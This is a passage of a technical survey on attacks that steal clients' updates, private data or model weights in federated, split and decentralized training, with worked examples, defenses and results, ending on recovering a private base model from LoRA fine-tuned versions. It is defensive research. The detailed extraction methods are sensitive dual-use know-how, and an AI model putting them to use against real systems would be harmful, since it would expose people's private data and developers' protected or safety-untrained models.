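These figures are for a learning rate of 0.001. At 0.01 the attack usually failed, even with few epochs. A passive server can therefore disaggregate updates only while the model is changing slowly.

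Gradient inversion works much better once the clients' updates are separated. Lam and colleagues tested it with one image per client and measured image quality by peak signal-to-noise ratio, where higher is better. The ratio was 6.1 decibels for a sum over 32 clients and 36.5 after disaggregation, the same as for a lone client. When updates vary between rounds, disaggregation recovers only each client's average update, which mixes the separate responses that model reconstruction relies on.

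Pasquini and colleagues object that the attack needs a frozen model, side information and clients that keep the same data. The last point is partly unfair, since the attack still worked in most tests where each client trained on a random 90 percent of its data. A more serious objection is that in very large deployments, phones may take part only once. All the phones in a round then have the same attendance record, so algebra cannot separate their updates.

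### Keeping the same clients together

Often the server already knows which clients took part in each round, so it doesn't need the hard search. *Securing Secure Aggregation* (So, Ali and colleagues, 2023) studies this case and shows that if the server picks clients at random, individual models leak after a number of rounds proportional to the number of clients. The analysis assumes the worst case, in which clients' models have stopped changing, as is roughly true near the end of training.

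To prevent this, they restrict which clients can appear together. The server divides the clients into fixed groups, and each round includes either all of a group or none of it. For example, 120 clients could form 20 groups of six, with two groups in every round. Even if the server observes all 190 possible pairs of groups and learns each group's total, it cannot break that total into smaller parts.

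Larger groups hide each client better but leave fewer combinations to choose from. They also exclude clients more often, because one unavailable phone in a group of six keeps the other five out. Ali and colleagues therefore weigh privacy against the average number of participants and how evenly clients take part.

The guarantee depends on the groups staying intact. If a client disconnects mid-round and the server still obtains the sum of the other clients' updates, it can subtract that from the sum for a full round to recover the missing client's update, provided the updates have not changed between the rounds. Five members who share their updates with the server can expose the sixth member's update. Clients also need a way to check which clients the server selects, since a dishonest server would not keep to the groups.

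### A different model for each client

Pasquini and colleagues found that an active server can expose one client's returned model in a single round, whatever the number of clients, without breaking the cryptography. The server sends the target the honest model and sends every other client a model that cannot learn.

This uses the ReLU units of the last section. If the server sets a unit's weights $w$ to 0 and its bias $b$ to −1, the unit outputs zero for every record, and small changes in $w$ or $b$ make no difference. The gradient is zero, so the client "trains" and returns the model unchanged. With $n$ clients and a dead model $\tilde\theta$, the secure sum of returned models is

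$$(n-1)\,\tilde\theta + \theta_{\text{target}}.$$

The server knows the dead model $\tilde\theta$, so it subtracts the other clients' copies of it from the total. If $\tilde\theta$ is 10 and the total from a thousand clients is 9,993, the other 999 clients contributed $999 \times 10 = 9{,}990$, and the target returned $9{,}993 - 9{,}990 = 3$.

The biases of the last layer usually still receive a gradient, so the server does not recover them exactly. It can avoid this by designing the network without them. A standard ResNet50, an image classifier with about 25 million parameters, has 1,000 of these biases.

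A second version of the attack is harder to notice. The server changes the target's model so that two chosen parameters receive a gradient only if a particular image is in the batch, and it switches off the same two parameters in everyone else's model. If the sum shows a change in those parameters, the target probably holds the image. On three image datasets, this inference was right about 99 percent of the time for batches of up to 128, and more than 96 percent in the worst case. Some false alarms came from similar-looking images. To set this up, the server needs a collection of images of the same general kind, such as other faces.

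This second version reveals a fact about the target's data but not its update. The first version recovers the returned model itself. The non-targets can easily detect the first version because their gradients are zero everywhere, but the target sees nothing unusual. Pasquini and colleagues suggest that a client with an all-zero gradient should leave the round before the secure sum. The number of remaining clients then falls below the protocol's minimum, and the server gets no total. This defense does not stop the second version, because honest training also produces many zero gradients.

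Clients can catch both by comparing hashes of the model they received, as in the last section. But clients normally have no direct connection to one another, so the server relays the hashes and could replace them. Each client therefore has to sign its hash, using a key that lets the others verify the signature.

Clients can also build the check into the masks by computing each mask from the pair's secret and a hash of the received model. If two clients received different models, their masks would differ and not cancel, so the server would receive a meaningless total.

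*On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, a 2025 survey, still lists inconsistent models among the threats and recommends verifying that all clients received the same model.

### One hundred sums about ten clients

*FedAttr* (Zhang, Guo and Huang, 2026) extracts individual updates from secure sums to find out which members of a federation trained on text that their license did not allow them to use. The owner of the text has watermarked it, so a language model trained on it shows a detectable bias. The finished global model may carry that bias, but this does not show which member introduced it.

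The server asks for sums over many subsets of clients in the same round. For target client $i$, it draws $M$ random sets $U_m$ that contain the target and $N$ others, and $M$ random sets $V_m$ of $N$ clients without the target. If $S$ denotes the secure sum over a set, the estimate is

$$\hat\Delta_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} S(U_m) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} S(V_m).$$

Suppose four clients have updates 4, −1, 2 and 1, and the server draws one set of each kind for client 1. The sum over clients 1, 2 and 3 is 5, and the sum over clients 2 and 4 is 0. The estimate is 5, while the true update is 4. Client 2 has canceled, but client 3 remains with a plus sign and client 4 with a minus sign. In general,

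$$\hat\Delta_i = \Delta_i + \sum_{j\neq i}\alpha_j\Delta_j,$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the share of the $U$ sets that contain client $j$ minus the share of the $V$ sets that do. These coefficients average zero over repeated draws, so the estimate is unbiased.

With $K$ clients in total, Zhang and colleagues bound the covariance of the leftover noise by

$$\frac{1}{p}\cdot\frac{2}{M}\cdot\frac{N(K-1-N)}{K-2}\,\Sigma,$$

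where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the other clients' updates and $p$ is the chance that a draw passes a check for sufficient noise. In the main experiment $K = 10$ and $N = M = 5$, so the factor in front of $\Sigma$, leaving out $1/p$, is $\frac25\times\frac{20}{8} = 1$. One estimate is therefore off by about as much as a typical client differs from the average of its peers.

That is good enough for attribution, because the detector only has to test whether adding the estimated update strengthens the watermark, and the scores add up over rounds. In tests with three violators among ten clients fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter language model, the system identified all three after five rounds and accused nobody else. When the clients' data differed strongly, it found only 67 percent of the violators, and when the data were split even more unevenly, it wrongly accused 11 percent of the innocent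 clients.

The paper's discussion describes the estimate as exact when $N = 1$, but its formula still gives a factor of 0.4. The factor reaches zero only at $N = K-1$, where one sum covers every client and the other omits only the target. Zhang and colleagues exclude that case and also reject draws in which the other clients' updates nearly cancel out.

The server can still recover the clients' updates despite these precautions. It makes $2M$ requests for each of ten clients, or 100 sums per round, and the sums contain only ten unknown updates. A hundred random sets of five or six clients almost always determine all ten, and the server can solve for them exactly as in the three-client example. All the sums come from the same round, so changes between rounds introduce no error. The paper's threat model includes a curious server, but its privacy theorem only limits how much a single estimate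 reveals about its target and does not cover a server that combines its requests.

The standard protocol would not answer these requests, since it releases only one sum per round. *FedAttr* assumes a more permissive version that accepts any sufficiently large subset. A minimum size offers little protection if the server can choose many overlapping subsets.

### Neighbors without a server

Some systems train without a server. Each participant, or node, exchanges models with a few neighbors and averages what it receives. A node can still solve for values held by nodes it never contacts.

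Three nodes in a row, A, B and C, hold the numbers 4, −1 and 3. A exchanges messages only with B. First B sends A its −1. Then B averages its number with those of both neighbors and sends A the result, $(4 - 1 + 3)/3 = 2$. A now has two of the three numbers and their average, so it can compute C's number as $3\times 2 - 4 + 1 = 3$.

*Privacy Attacks in Decentralized Learning* (El Mrini, Cyffers and Bellet, 2024) turns this into an attack on larger networks, where the attacker collects its neighbors' messages and solves the resulting linear system. The paper extends the attack to training, in which every node also takes gradient steps between exchanges, and recovers private data from nodes outside the attacker's neighborhood. A single attacker often recovers data from a surprisingly large number of nodes, depending on the shape of the network and the attacker's position in it.

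Symmetry can keep a node's individual number hidden. If B had two further neighbors, C and D, with no other connections and equal weights, A could learn only the sum of their numbers, because every message reaching A would depend on C and D only through that sum.

### From one update to a local model

Disaggregation, the multi-round attack, inconsistent models and *FedAttr* recover updates or returned models, exactly or with some error. The two attacks by fellow clients recover images, and the attack on serverless training also recovers private data. Pasquini and colleagues say they recover a client's "local model," by which they mean the model it last returned. None of these works goes on to recover the client's own optimum.

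For linear models with full-batch training, the continuation needs no new idea. A client's update changes from round to round, but the rule that produces it does not. If the server knows the set $A_t$ of clients who took part in round $t$, it can write the sum as

$$\sum_{c\in A_t}\Delta_c^t = \sum_{c\in A_t}\left(v_c - W_c\theta^t\right)$$

and solve for every $W_c$ and $v_c$ instead of the individual updates. With $n$ clients and $d$ parameters there are $n\,d(d+1)$ unknowns, and each round supplies $d$ equations. The server therefore needs at least $n(d+1)$ rounds, or 120 for ten clients and a model with 11 parameters. It can then compute each local model as $W_c^{-1}v_c$.

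This calculation is not in the papers. It works only if the server knows which clients participated, and if both participation and the global model keep varying enough to make the equations independent. The server cannot separate clients who always participate together, so fixed groups would still work as a defense. With batches, every sum includes the noise of all participants, and the server would need many more rounds.

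For neural networks, a server that can send inconsistent models could combine the dead-model trick with Algorithm 3 from the last section. It would send each forged model to the target and a dead one to everyone else, then subtract to obtain the target's reply. No one appears to have tried this. It would be slow, because each round yields only one client's reply, so attacking ten clients for 50 rounds each would take 500 rounds. It would also be conspicuous, because in every round nine clients would find that their gradients were zero.

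## A participant who holds only some of the layers

In ordinary federated learning every client receives the whole global model, so the server's operator cannot keep it from them. Split learning divides the network itself. A client runs the first few layers on its own records, a server runs the rest, and neither should obtain the other's layers. For each batch:

1. The client runs its records through its layers and sends the outputs, called activations, to the server, usually with the labels.
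2. The server runs the activations through its own layers, computes the loss, and updates those layers.
3. The server returns the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations.
4. The client uses that gradient to update its own layers.

Several clients can take turns, each starting from the layers the previous client trained. In a U-shaped variant, the client also keeps the last layer and the labels. In split federated learning, clients work in parallel and a server averages their layers as in FedAvg. If that server also runs the later layers, it sees the clients' layers, so only its own layers are secret.

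### A single server layer reveals itself

Suppose the server holds one linear layer followed by softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities. The client sends an activation vector $h$. The matrix $W$ has one row $w_i$ per class, the scores are $z = Wh$, and the probabilities are $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the server returns

$$g = W^T(p - y),$$

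where $y$ has a 1 at the labeled class and 0 elsewhere. The probabilities depend on $h$ but not on the label. If the client sends the same $h$ with label $a$ and then with label $b$, they cancel:

$$g_a - g_b = w_b - w_a.$$

Take three classes, two activations and

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 1\\ 1 & 4\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The client sends $h = (0,0)$. All scores are zero, so each probability is $\tfrac13$ and $W^Tp$ is the average row of $W$, $(2,2)$. The server returns $(2,2)-(4,1) = (-2,1)$ for label 1, $(1,-2)$ for label 2 and $(1,1)$ for label 3. Subtracting the first answer from the third gives $w_1 - w_3 = (3,0)$, and subtracting the second from the third gives $w_2 - w_3 = (0,3)$.

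The client still doesn't know $w_3$, so it sets that row to zero and uses the rows $(3,0)$, $(0,3)$ and $(0,0)$. Each is the true row minus $(1,1)$. For $h = (1,2)$ the true scores are 6, 9 and 3, and the copy's are 3, 6 and 0. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the probabilities are identical for this and every other input. The copy also returns the same gradients, because the entries of $p-y$ add up to zero and the shift cancels.

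The client can work out probabilities that the server never sends. The gradient for label 3 equals $p_1(w_1-w_3) + p_2(w_2-w_3)$, which here is $(3p_1, 3p_2)$. Since the server returned $(1,1)$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are both $\tfrac13$. This works whenever the row differences are linearly independent. If the layer has biases, the client can find their differences from the ratios of the probabilities.

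The server's weights must not change between the queries. The client can ensure this by putting all the labeled copies of $h$ into one batch, because the server computes a separate gradient for each example before it updates its weights. Outsiders can also recover an output layer through a public interface, but they cannot choose the activations directly.

The exact method works for only one layer. *Model Extraction Attacks on Split Federated Learning* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier result for two-layer networks with ReLU units. In these networks, gradients reveal how much each unit bends the output but not on which side of the bend the unit is active. For example, the slopes of $\max(0,x)$ and $\max(0,-x)$ both rise by 1 at zero. Identifying the active side requires predictions, which the server can withhold.

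### A client copies the server's layers

Li and colleagues therefore tried approximate attacks. Their target was VGG-11, an 11-layer image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes. It classifies 91.9 percent of test images correctly. The attacker is a client who holds the first layers, knows the architecture of the others, and receives gradients but no predictions. In every attack, he attaches randomly initialized layers to the ones he has and trains them:

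- With *crafted inputs*, he starts from noise and uses the server's gradients to change each input until the server's loss for a chosen label is small. He then trains on these inputs.
- With *generated inputs*, he trains a generator network to produce such inputs.
- With *gradient matching*, he trains his layers to return the same gradients as the server's, using photographs from a related collection, CIFAR-100.
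- With *real images*, he simply trains on part of the real training set and ignores the gradients.

The table gives the copy's accuracy in percent. In each cell, the first number is for fine-tuning, where the server's layers stay almost fixed, and the second is for training from scratch with ten clients. The attacker with real images has 1,000 in the fine-tuning case and 5,000 in the from-scratch case.

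| Attack | 2 server layers | 5 server layers | 8 server layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafted inputs | 91.6 / 86.0 | 83.5 / 35.6 | 35.5 / 15.3 |
| Generated inputs | 91.9 / 86.0 | 84.9 / 40.0 | 18.8 / 17.5 |
| Gradient matching | 92.0 / 53.1 | 80.3 / 12.1 | 12.5 / 10.9 |
| Real images | 92.1 / 90.6 | 90.8 / 89.9 | 70.3 / 78.6 |

When the server keeps two layers, gradient matching produces the closest copy of the target model. The copy's fidelity, the share of test images for which it chooses the same class as the target, is 99.87 percent. When the server keeps eight layers, the copy does little better than guessing. Gradient matching also fails when the server's layers are still changing, because the attacker is then matching gradients from many different models. The paper's text reports about 86 percent accuracy for the attacks without training data against five changing layers, but its results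 show that figure for two layers.

In most settings the best attack uses nothing that the server sends. An attacker who trained all 11 layers on the same 1,000 images reached only 49.6 percent accuracy, so the six layers he already held added 41 points. Those layers turn photographs into features that are easy to classify, so a small dataset is enough to train the remaining layers. When the server holds eight layers and the attacker has 5,000 images, the layers he holds add only 6 points (78.6 percent against 72.6), and most of the copy's accuracy comes from his own data.

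The resulting copy behaves like the original but probably has quite different parameters. Li and colleagues repeated the attacks with copies that had one layer more or fewer, or wider or narrower layers. Training on real images still gave about 90 percent against five server layers. Gradient matching fell from 66 percent to between 11 and 18 percent, in a test that used fewer queries than those in the table.

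Results vary with the task and the network. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the copy trained on 1,000 real images was more than 20 points less accurate than the target. Li and colleagues call MobileNetV2, a smaller classifier, more resistant than VGG-11, which is true for training on real images. But gradient matching against five MobileNetV2 blocks reached 91.9 percent accuracy in fine-tuning, within two points of the target.

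Attackers who send noise or wrong labels also leave a trace, since they lower the shared model's accuracy by 2 to 3 points. *EMGAN* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) improved the attack on a model still in training. Against five server layers of VGG-11, it reached 81.3 percent with no training data, compared with 45.5 percent for the best earlier method. With 50 training images, the copy was 7 points below the target.

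### A server copies the client's layers

The server cannot choose or see the client's inputs. *UnSplit* (Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek, 2021) assumes that the server knows only the architecture of the client's layers and the activations it receives. The server guesses both an input and a set of weights, then alternates between adjusting the input so that the guessed layers produce the observed activations and adjusting the weights with the input held fixed. A penalty on noisy images steers the guessed input toward plausible pictures.

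A guess can match the activations and still be wrong. If a layer multiplies its input by one weight and outputs 6, the weight may be 2 and the input 3, or the other way round. The attack therefore relies on the penalty and the architecture to narrow down the answer, which gets harder with each additional layer. The table shows the copied layers' accuracy, in percent, on three sets of small images: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and CIFAR-10.

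| Client layers | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.5 | 86.1 | 58.0 |
| 2 | 95.7 | 84.3 | 54.0 |
| 3 | 93.8 | 81.2 | 55.2 |
| 4 | 76.3 | 66.2 | 43.7 |
| 5 | 65.3 | 11.5 | 46.8 |
| 6 | 63.3 | 16.1 | 18.5 |
| Original model | 98 | 88 | 71 |

Gao and Zhang (2023), in *PCAT*, later found that UnSplit's copy of two client layers was 34.7 points less accurate than the original on MNIST, whereas Erdoğan and colleagues had found a gap of about 2 points. The two groups used different networks, which may explain the disagreement. If so, the attack is hard to rely on because its accuracy depends so much on the network.

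In PCAT, short for pseudo-client attack, the server trains a substitute for the client's layers without needing the client's architecture or activations. It does need a small set of labeled examples for the same task, between 0.1 and 5 percent as many as the client has. The server feeds these examples through the substitute and then through its own layers, and trains only the substitute to produce the right labels. The server's layers work only with the kind of features the client sends, so the substitute must learn to produce similar ones. The client's attack with real images works the same way, with the roles reversed.

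The server does better if it trains the substitute while the real training is running. The substitute then learns alongside the client from the same sequence of server layers, instead of having to fit the finished ones. Gao and Zhang report how far the stolen model's accuracy fell below the original's, in percentage points:

| Client layers | Server's data, share of client's | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
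|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1–1% | 0.20 | 2.10 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 1–5% | 1.09 | 4.78 | 3.49 |

The gap grew to 10 points with four client layers of MobileNet on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 200 classes. Comparing the two rows understates the effect of depth, because the server had more data in the second row.

*A Stealthy Wrongdoer* (2024) objects that PCAT relies too heavily on access to some of the private data. The paper's attack, FORA, trains a substitute that imitates the client's features, mainly to reconstruct records. *Oops!... They Stole it Again* (2025), a survey, describes a shift from early attacks that clients could easily detect to less detectable ones like PCAT and FORA. A server running PCAT follows the protocol exactly, so the client sees nothing unusual.

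Keeping the labels and only the last layer at the client gives little protection. Erdoğan and colleagues show that the server can try every possible label in a copy of that layer and keep the one whose gradient best matches the client's. In their tests, the server inferred every label correctly and could then train its own last layer. When the client kept two layers in Gao and Zhang's tests on MNIST, this method did no better than guessing, but PCAT inferred 96.6 percent of the labels.

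### Where to cut, and what defenses cost

Each layer that moves from the attacker to the other side makes the missing part of the model harder to copy. It adds unknown parameters, and its effect mixes with those of the layers around it, so the attacker can infer less about any one layer from the messages. The attacker also holds less of the model and must learn the rest from data. Once enough layers are missing, this has little advantage over training a whole model from scratch.

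Moving the cut to protect one side makes the other more vulnerable. Giving more layers to the server protects them from clients but leaves the client with a shallow part that the server can copy or invert. When Li and colleagues increased the server's share of VGG-11 from four layers to five, the error of images reconstructed from the client's activations fell from 0.0217 to 0.0114. Giving more layers to the client has the opposite effects, and makes the client do more of the computation that split learning was supposed to spare it.

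Li and colleagues tested L1 regularization, which penalizes large weights in the client's layers so that they extract less useful features. Against an attacker with 1,000 real images and five server layers, the strongest setting lowered the copy's accuracy from 90.2 to 76.5 percent and the real model's from 91.7 to 85.0 percent. With four server layers, it lowered the real model's accuracy by more than 8 points, to 83.0 percent, yet left the copy only 2.4 points behind.

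A client can defend itself with distance correlation, which adds a term to the loss that penalizes statistical dependence between the records and the activations. Erdoğan and colleagues tested this defense with three client layers. On Fashion-MNIST, strengthening the term lowered the client's accuracy from 84.1 to 82.3 percent, while the copies scored 84.1 and 82.7 percent. On MNIST, one copy scored 98.5 percent, a point above the original, which they attribute to randomness. The defense made reconstructed images somewhat worse but didn't protect the layers. Gao and Zhang found that it also had little effect on PCAT, as expected, since that attack doesn't use activations.

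A client can also replace its labels with a secret code. According to *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), this defeats the basic version of PCAT, because the server's last layers learn the coded labels and mislead the substitute. An improved version gets around the code by training several models in parallel and keeping the best match.

*Split Happens* (2025) proposes a cryptographic defense called function secret sharing. The client masks its activations, and two servers each compute one share of the result, so neither can read the activations unless they collude. Masking would stop UnSplit, but it would stop PCAT only if the servers also could not run their layers on their own inputs.

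### Large models trained by strangers

Decentralized training also divides a network, but on a larger scale. Volunteers pool their computers to train a model too big for any one of them. In pipeline parallelism, each computer, or node, holds a block of consecutive layers called a stage. It receives activations from the stage before and sends its own to the stage after. Several nodes hold the same stage in case one drops out.

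Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, want such a group to sell access to its model and share the revenue. This works only if no participant can obtain a full copy. They work at Pluralis Research, which develops decentralized training, and cite a public run that trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model this way.

A participant can collect the stages one at a time by repeatedly leaving and rejoining under a new name. Suppose a pipeline has 20 stages with ten replicas each, the protocol assigns nodes at random in every time step, and the attacker owns one node in a thousand. After 1,000 steps, the probability that he has seen every stage is 99.9 percent.

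Long and colleagues prevent this by changing the weights on both sides of each boundary without changing what the network computes. If stage 1 ends with a matrix $V$ and stage 2 begins with a matrix $U$, the nodes pick a random invertible matrix $T$ and replace

$$V \leftarrow VT, \qquad U \leftarrow T^{-1}U.$$

The product $VU$ stays the same. They then discard $T$ and later repeat the process with a new one.

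Suppose each stage multiplies its input by a single number, stage 1 by 4 and stage 2 by 3, so that together they multiply by 12. A transform of 2 at the boundary between them multiplies stage 1's number by 2 and divides stage 2's by 2, giving 8 and 1.5. A second transform, of 5, gives 40 and 0.3, and the total is still 12. An attacker who copied stage 1 before the transforms and stage 2 after them has 4 and 0.3, which give only 1.2. He is missing the transforms' combined factor of 10. In a model with 2,048 activations at each boundary, the missing factor is a matrix with about 4.2 million entries.

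A node knows the transform applied in the step when it took its copy, so it could link that copy to one from the step before. New nodes therefore wait two steps before they take part. In transformers, skip connections carry activations past a block of layers. The weights on that path change with the transforms on both sides of the stage, which makes it harder to match stages pair by pair.

In the company's measurements, the scheme appears to add little overhead. With a transform every 30 seconds, running a 1-billion-parameter Llama model takes about 3 percent longer and needs 10 percent more graphics memory. After 10,000 transforms, the model's predictions were practically unchanged. Training takes 1.6 percent longer, and the final loss of three GPT-2 models stayed within 0.01 of normal. The tests used the Muon optimizer because the squared gradients that Adam stores can't be carried through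 a transform. All the tests were simulations on a single machine. Long and colleagues also acknowledge that if nobody can assemble the weights, nobody can inspect them for safety or shut the model down by removing them.

### What the transforms hide

The algebra proves that the network's output doesn't change, apart from rounding. It also shows that incompatible weights alone don't determine the missing transform, because infinitely many matrices would fit. Long and colleagues mostly use random orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect the activations, with each matrix equally likely to be drawn.

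That argument does not cover activations, which nodes also see. If the same inputs pass through the boundary at two times, the later activations equal the earlier ones multiplied by the missing matrix. With enough independent activations, the attacker can solve for the matrix. Long and colleagues reply that inputs rarely repeat, and that other nodes would notice an attacker who forced a repeat by sending false activations. They did not test this detection. *SENTINEL* (2026) points out that current systems exchange activations without verification, and proposes verifier nodes, which it tested on 128 computers in different places. These are meant to catch nodes that corrupt training, which a careful attacker trying to steal the model would avoid doing.

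The attacker may not need identical inputs to estimate the transform. Suppose two activations have standard deviations of 3 and 1, and later 1 and 3. If the data are similar and the transform is orthogonal, it has swapped the two directions, possibly with a change of sign that their averages could reveal. In 2,048 dimensions, the attacker would compare the covariance matrices of the activations. This would be imprecise for directions that vary about equally, but it might give the attacker a good starting point for further training. The paper does not consider this possibility.

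### The cost of collusion

If nodes change places at random in every step, the attacker needs copies of all the stages within three consecutive steps. For $S$ stages with $R$ replicas each, an attacker who owns a fraction $p$ of the nodes succeeds within $T$ steps with a probability of about

$$(T-2)\left(1-(1-p)^{3R}\right)^S,$$

as long as the result is small. Long and colleagues conclude that success is unlikely if $3pR$ is below about 0.2.

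Beyond that point the risk rises steeply. In the earlier pipeline with 20 stages and ten replicas, a transform every 30 seconds for a year comes to about a million steps. Over that year, a coalition with 1 percent of the nodes has about two chances in a million of getting a complete set. With 2 percent the chance is about 15 percent, and with 3 percent a complete set should turn up roughly every ten days. More replicas make the system more reliable but lower the number of colluders it can tolerate.

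The formula doesn't account for attackers who keep a node on one stage. Such a node learns every transform at both of the stage's boundaries and can save them. Suppose a third stage multiplies by 5, so the whole pipeline multiplies by 60. An attacker with two nodes copies stages 1 and 2 at the same moment, as 8 and 1.5. One node stays on stage 2 and records transforms of 2 and 3 at the boundary with stage 3. The other leaves and rejoins until it lands on stage 3, which by then multiplies by $5/6$. The attacker multiplies the saved 1.5 by $2 \times 3 = 6$ to get 9. The three copied stages then multiply by $8 \times 9 \times \tfrac56 = 60$, the same as the whole pipeline.

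He can then keep the second node at stage 3 and send the first to look for stage 4. Two nodes could work through the whole pipeline this way despite the waiting period, because one is always present to record the transforms. Long and colleagues recommend that nodes keep their stage once assigned, and that those waiting longest get the next free place. This slows the node that moves but helps the one that stays. The two-node method isn't in the paper. It would work best on a finished model, since during training the weights also change for other reasons.

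### The cost of retraining

An attacker with a full set of incompatible stages can join them and try to repair the resulting model by training it. Long and colleagues tested this on the Llama model with every boundary between layers mismatched. At first the stitched model was no better than a random one. They measured its progress by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Reaching a perplexity of 20 took at least 60 percent of the training a new model would have needed, and reaching 17 took about 80 percent, or 16 billion tokens (word fragments).

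These figures are what one attack required, and a better one could require less. The attacker fine-tuned the entire model, although the stolen weights were correct and only the transforms between them were missing. The attacker could instead freeze the weights and train one matrix per boundary. The paper also gives no results for a model with only a few mismatched boundaries, which is what an attacker would have after copying several neighboring stages at once.

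Long and colleagues express the cost of retraining a missing stage as $\alpha$, a fraction of the original training cost, but do not measure it. The image experiments suggest that $\alpha$ could be small. A client with six of VGG-11's 11 layers needed only 1,000 images to replace the other five almost perfectly, though the layers of a language model may be harder to replace.

Being able to retrain one stage would also make collusion much easier. In the example above, the coalition with 2 percent of the nodes would collect 19 of the 20 stages within three steps about 24 times as often as all 20, or between three and four times a year. The 19 stages could also come from different periods. A new stage learns to convert the activations it receives into the input the next stage needs, so it could join two halves that the attacker collected months apart.

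## Deployed models recovered from fine-tuned versions and from outputs

An adversary who starts after training has only what the developer released. Several fine-tuned versions of a model can be enough to recover the entire original. Attacks that only query a model have so far recovered just its last layer.

### One base under several versions

A developer may publish fine-tuned versions of a model and keep the base private, for example because it has had no safety training. A cheap way to fine-tune a model is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix $W$ and trains a small change to it. The change is the product of a tall, thin matrix $B$ with $r$ columns and a short, wide matrix $A$ with $r$ rows:

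$$W' = W + BA.$$

The number $r$ is the rank of the change. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096 and $r$ is 64, $B$ and $A$ together have about 524,000 entries, while $W$ has 16.8 million. After the developer adds the change to $W$, the public sees $W'$ but not $W$, $B$ or $A$.

Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, showed how to get $W$ back from several versions. In their method, Spectral DeTuning, the attacker's first guess at the base is the average of the versions. He then repeats two steps:

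1. He subtracts the current guess from each version and reduces each difference to rank $r$. For this he uses singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits a matrix into rank-one pieces of decreasing size, and keeps only the $r$ largest. The result is his estimate of that version's change.
2. He subtracts each estimated change from its version and averages what remains. This is his new guess.

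Suppose the base is

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 1 & 2\\ 0 & 4 & 1\\ 3 & 2 & 6\end{pmatrix},$$

and each of three versions adds 6 to a different entry on the diagonal, which is a change of rank one. The other entries never change, so it is enough to follow the diagonals. The versions have $(11,4,6)$, $(5,10,6)$ and $(5,4,12)$, and their average is $(7,6,8)$, which is 2 too high everywhere. Subtracting the average from the first version leaves $(4,-2,-2)$. The largest piece is the 4, so the attacker keeps that and drops the rest. Taking 4 away from the first version gives $(7,4,6)$, and the same steps turn the others into $(5,6,6)$ and $(5,4,8)$. Their average is about $(5.67, 4.67, 6.67)$.

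One iteration has cut the error from 2 to two thirds. Each further iteration divides it by three, so after ten in total it is about 0.00003. In a real model the changes spread over every entry of the matrix, so the attacker can't spot them by eye, but he runs the same calculation separately for each layer.

### Three models tested

Horwitz and colleagues attacked a vision transformer (ViT) that classifies images, the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, and Mistral-7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters. The fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion came from a public marketplace. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral themselves, first on example conversations (SFT) and then on pairs of better and worse answers (DPO).

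The table gives the base-10 logarithm of the mean squared error, averaged over the layers. A value of −16 means a typical error of $10^{-8}$ per weight.

| Base model | Versions used | One fine-tuned version | Average of the versions | Spectral DeTuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 5 | −4.6 | −5.2 | −15.9 |
| Stable Diffusion | 5 | −6.9 | −7.5 | −17.8 |
| Mistral-7B, SFT | 12 | −8.7 | −9.3 | −16.5 |
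| Mistral-7B, DPO | 8 | −9.9 | −10.8 | −22.1 |

The recovered models also behaved like the originals. On a measure of visual difference where 0 means no difference, pictures from the recovered Stable Diffusion differed from the original's by 0.009, while those from a fine-tuned version differed by 0.514.

The attack recovers the whole model. In Mistral, LoRA fine-tuning changed only the attention matrices, which hold roughly a fifth of the parameters. The other layers are identical in every fine-tuned version, so the attacker can copy them. Horwitz and colleagues estimate that a cluster of desktop graphics cards could recover the original attention matrices in under five minutes, without training data and without running the model.

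The attacker doesn't need to know the ranks of the low-rank changes beforehand. Subtracting one version from another cancels the base, and the rank of the difference is at most the sum of the ranks of the two changes. Comparing all the pairs gave the correct ranks in hundreds of tests. The subtraction also reveals a version from a different base, because the difference then has full rank. The attacker can also tell whether he has succeeded, which an adversary who reconstructs a neural network in federated learning mostly cannot. If his base and low-rank changes add up almost exactly to the released versions, the base is almost certainly right. The correlation between this measure of fit and the true error was 0.994.

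By the table's measure, the DPO versions' squared distance from the base was about 17 times smaller than the SFT versions'. This is odd because each DPO version continued the training of an SFT version, so it should have been at least about as far from the base. Perhaps the DPO versions contained only the changes from the second stage. If so, the test did not undo the two-stage training that a deployed model would normally have had.

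### When the base stays hidden

A single version isn't enough to identify the base, since any low-rank change could have produced it. Two versions aren't enough either. If their diagonals are $(11,4,6)$ and $(5,10,6)$, the base might be $(5,4,6)$, with 6 added to a different entry in each version, or $(11,10,6)$, with 6 subtracted from a different entry in each. The changes have rank one in both cases.

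With a third version, the attacker can generally identify the directions that belong to the first version's change. The attacker subtracts the second and third versions separately from the first, and those directions are the ones that appear in both differences. This argument isn't in the paper, and it requires exact numbers and changes that share no directions, each with a rank of at most a third of the matrix's smaller side.

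The published method needs more than that. With five versions of the ViT, the error was −15.6 at rank 8 but −4.8 at rank 32, hardly better than using a fine-tuned version unchanged. A second set of results, printed under the same label but perhaps from a different number of versions, reached −9.6 at rank 32. The ViT's attention matrices are 768 by 768, and 32 is far below a third of 768, so the algorithm is probably at fault and a better one could succeed on the same versions. The published method can also work at high ranks, as it did with six Stable Diffusion versions of ranks 8 to 100, where the error was −14.5.

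Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight freely, so the changes have no low-rank structure for the attacker to look for. Horwitz and colleagues leave that case open. Rounding could also interfere with the attack. Many developers publish weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which a weight near 0.01 can be off by 0.00003. That error is thousands of times larger than those in the table, and the paper reports no test on versions rounded this way.

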